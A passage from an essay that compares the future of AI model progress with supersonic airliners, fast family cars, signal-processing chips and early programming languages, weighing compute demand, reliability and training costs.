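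So far, demand at the top of the market has been stronger than demand for supersonic flights was. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* argues that demand for computing power far exceeds supply, partly because agents call a model many times for one job and partly because more useful models get more use. Airlines had no comparable shortage of supersonic seats. But strong demand today doesn't prove that customers would pay for a trillion-dollar training run, so Raffel may still turn out to be right.

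idiallo makes a similar point about usefulness with a car analogy. A family car that can do 130 miles an hour is no quicker on the school run, and idiallo thinks GPT-4 was already fast enough for most practical purposes. On this view, models should next become cheaper and more dependable, much as cars gained better brakes and airbags. Models have become cheaper to run at a given level of capability, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. GPT-4 also couldn't do many of the long coding jobs that people now give to agents, so capability gains since then have had more practical use than the analogy suggests.

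Two replies to heywoods on Hacker News suggested other comparisons. One likened language models to digital signal processors, specialised chips that can keep improving at their own job without transforming the rest of computing. This fits models' uneven strengths, but it looked more convincing before the same general models were writing software, attacking simulated networks and proving theorems. The other reply likened them to the first high-level programming languages, which let people instruct a computer without writing its machine code. This comparison explains how models change what users can do, but it is little help in predicting how fast the models will improve.

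Measurements could help decide between the clock-speed and airliner analogies. If developers hit something like the power wall, larger training runs would stop producing better base models, even for companies willing to pay for them. If Raffel is right, the best models would still be improving when customers switched to cheaper ones, and developers would cut back on large runs because they could no longer recover the cost.
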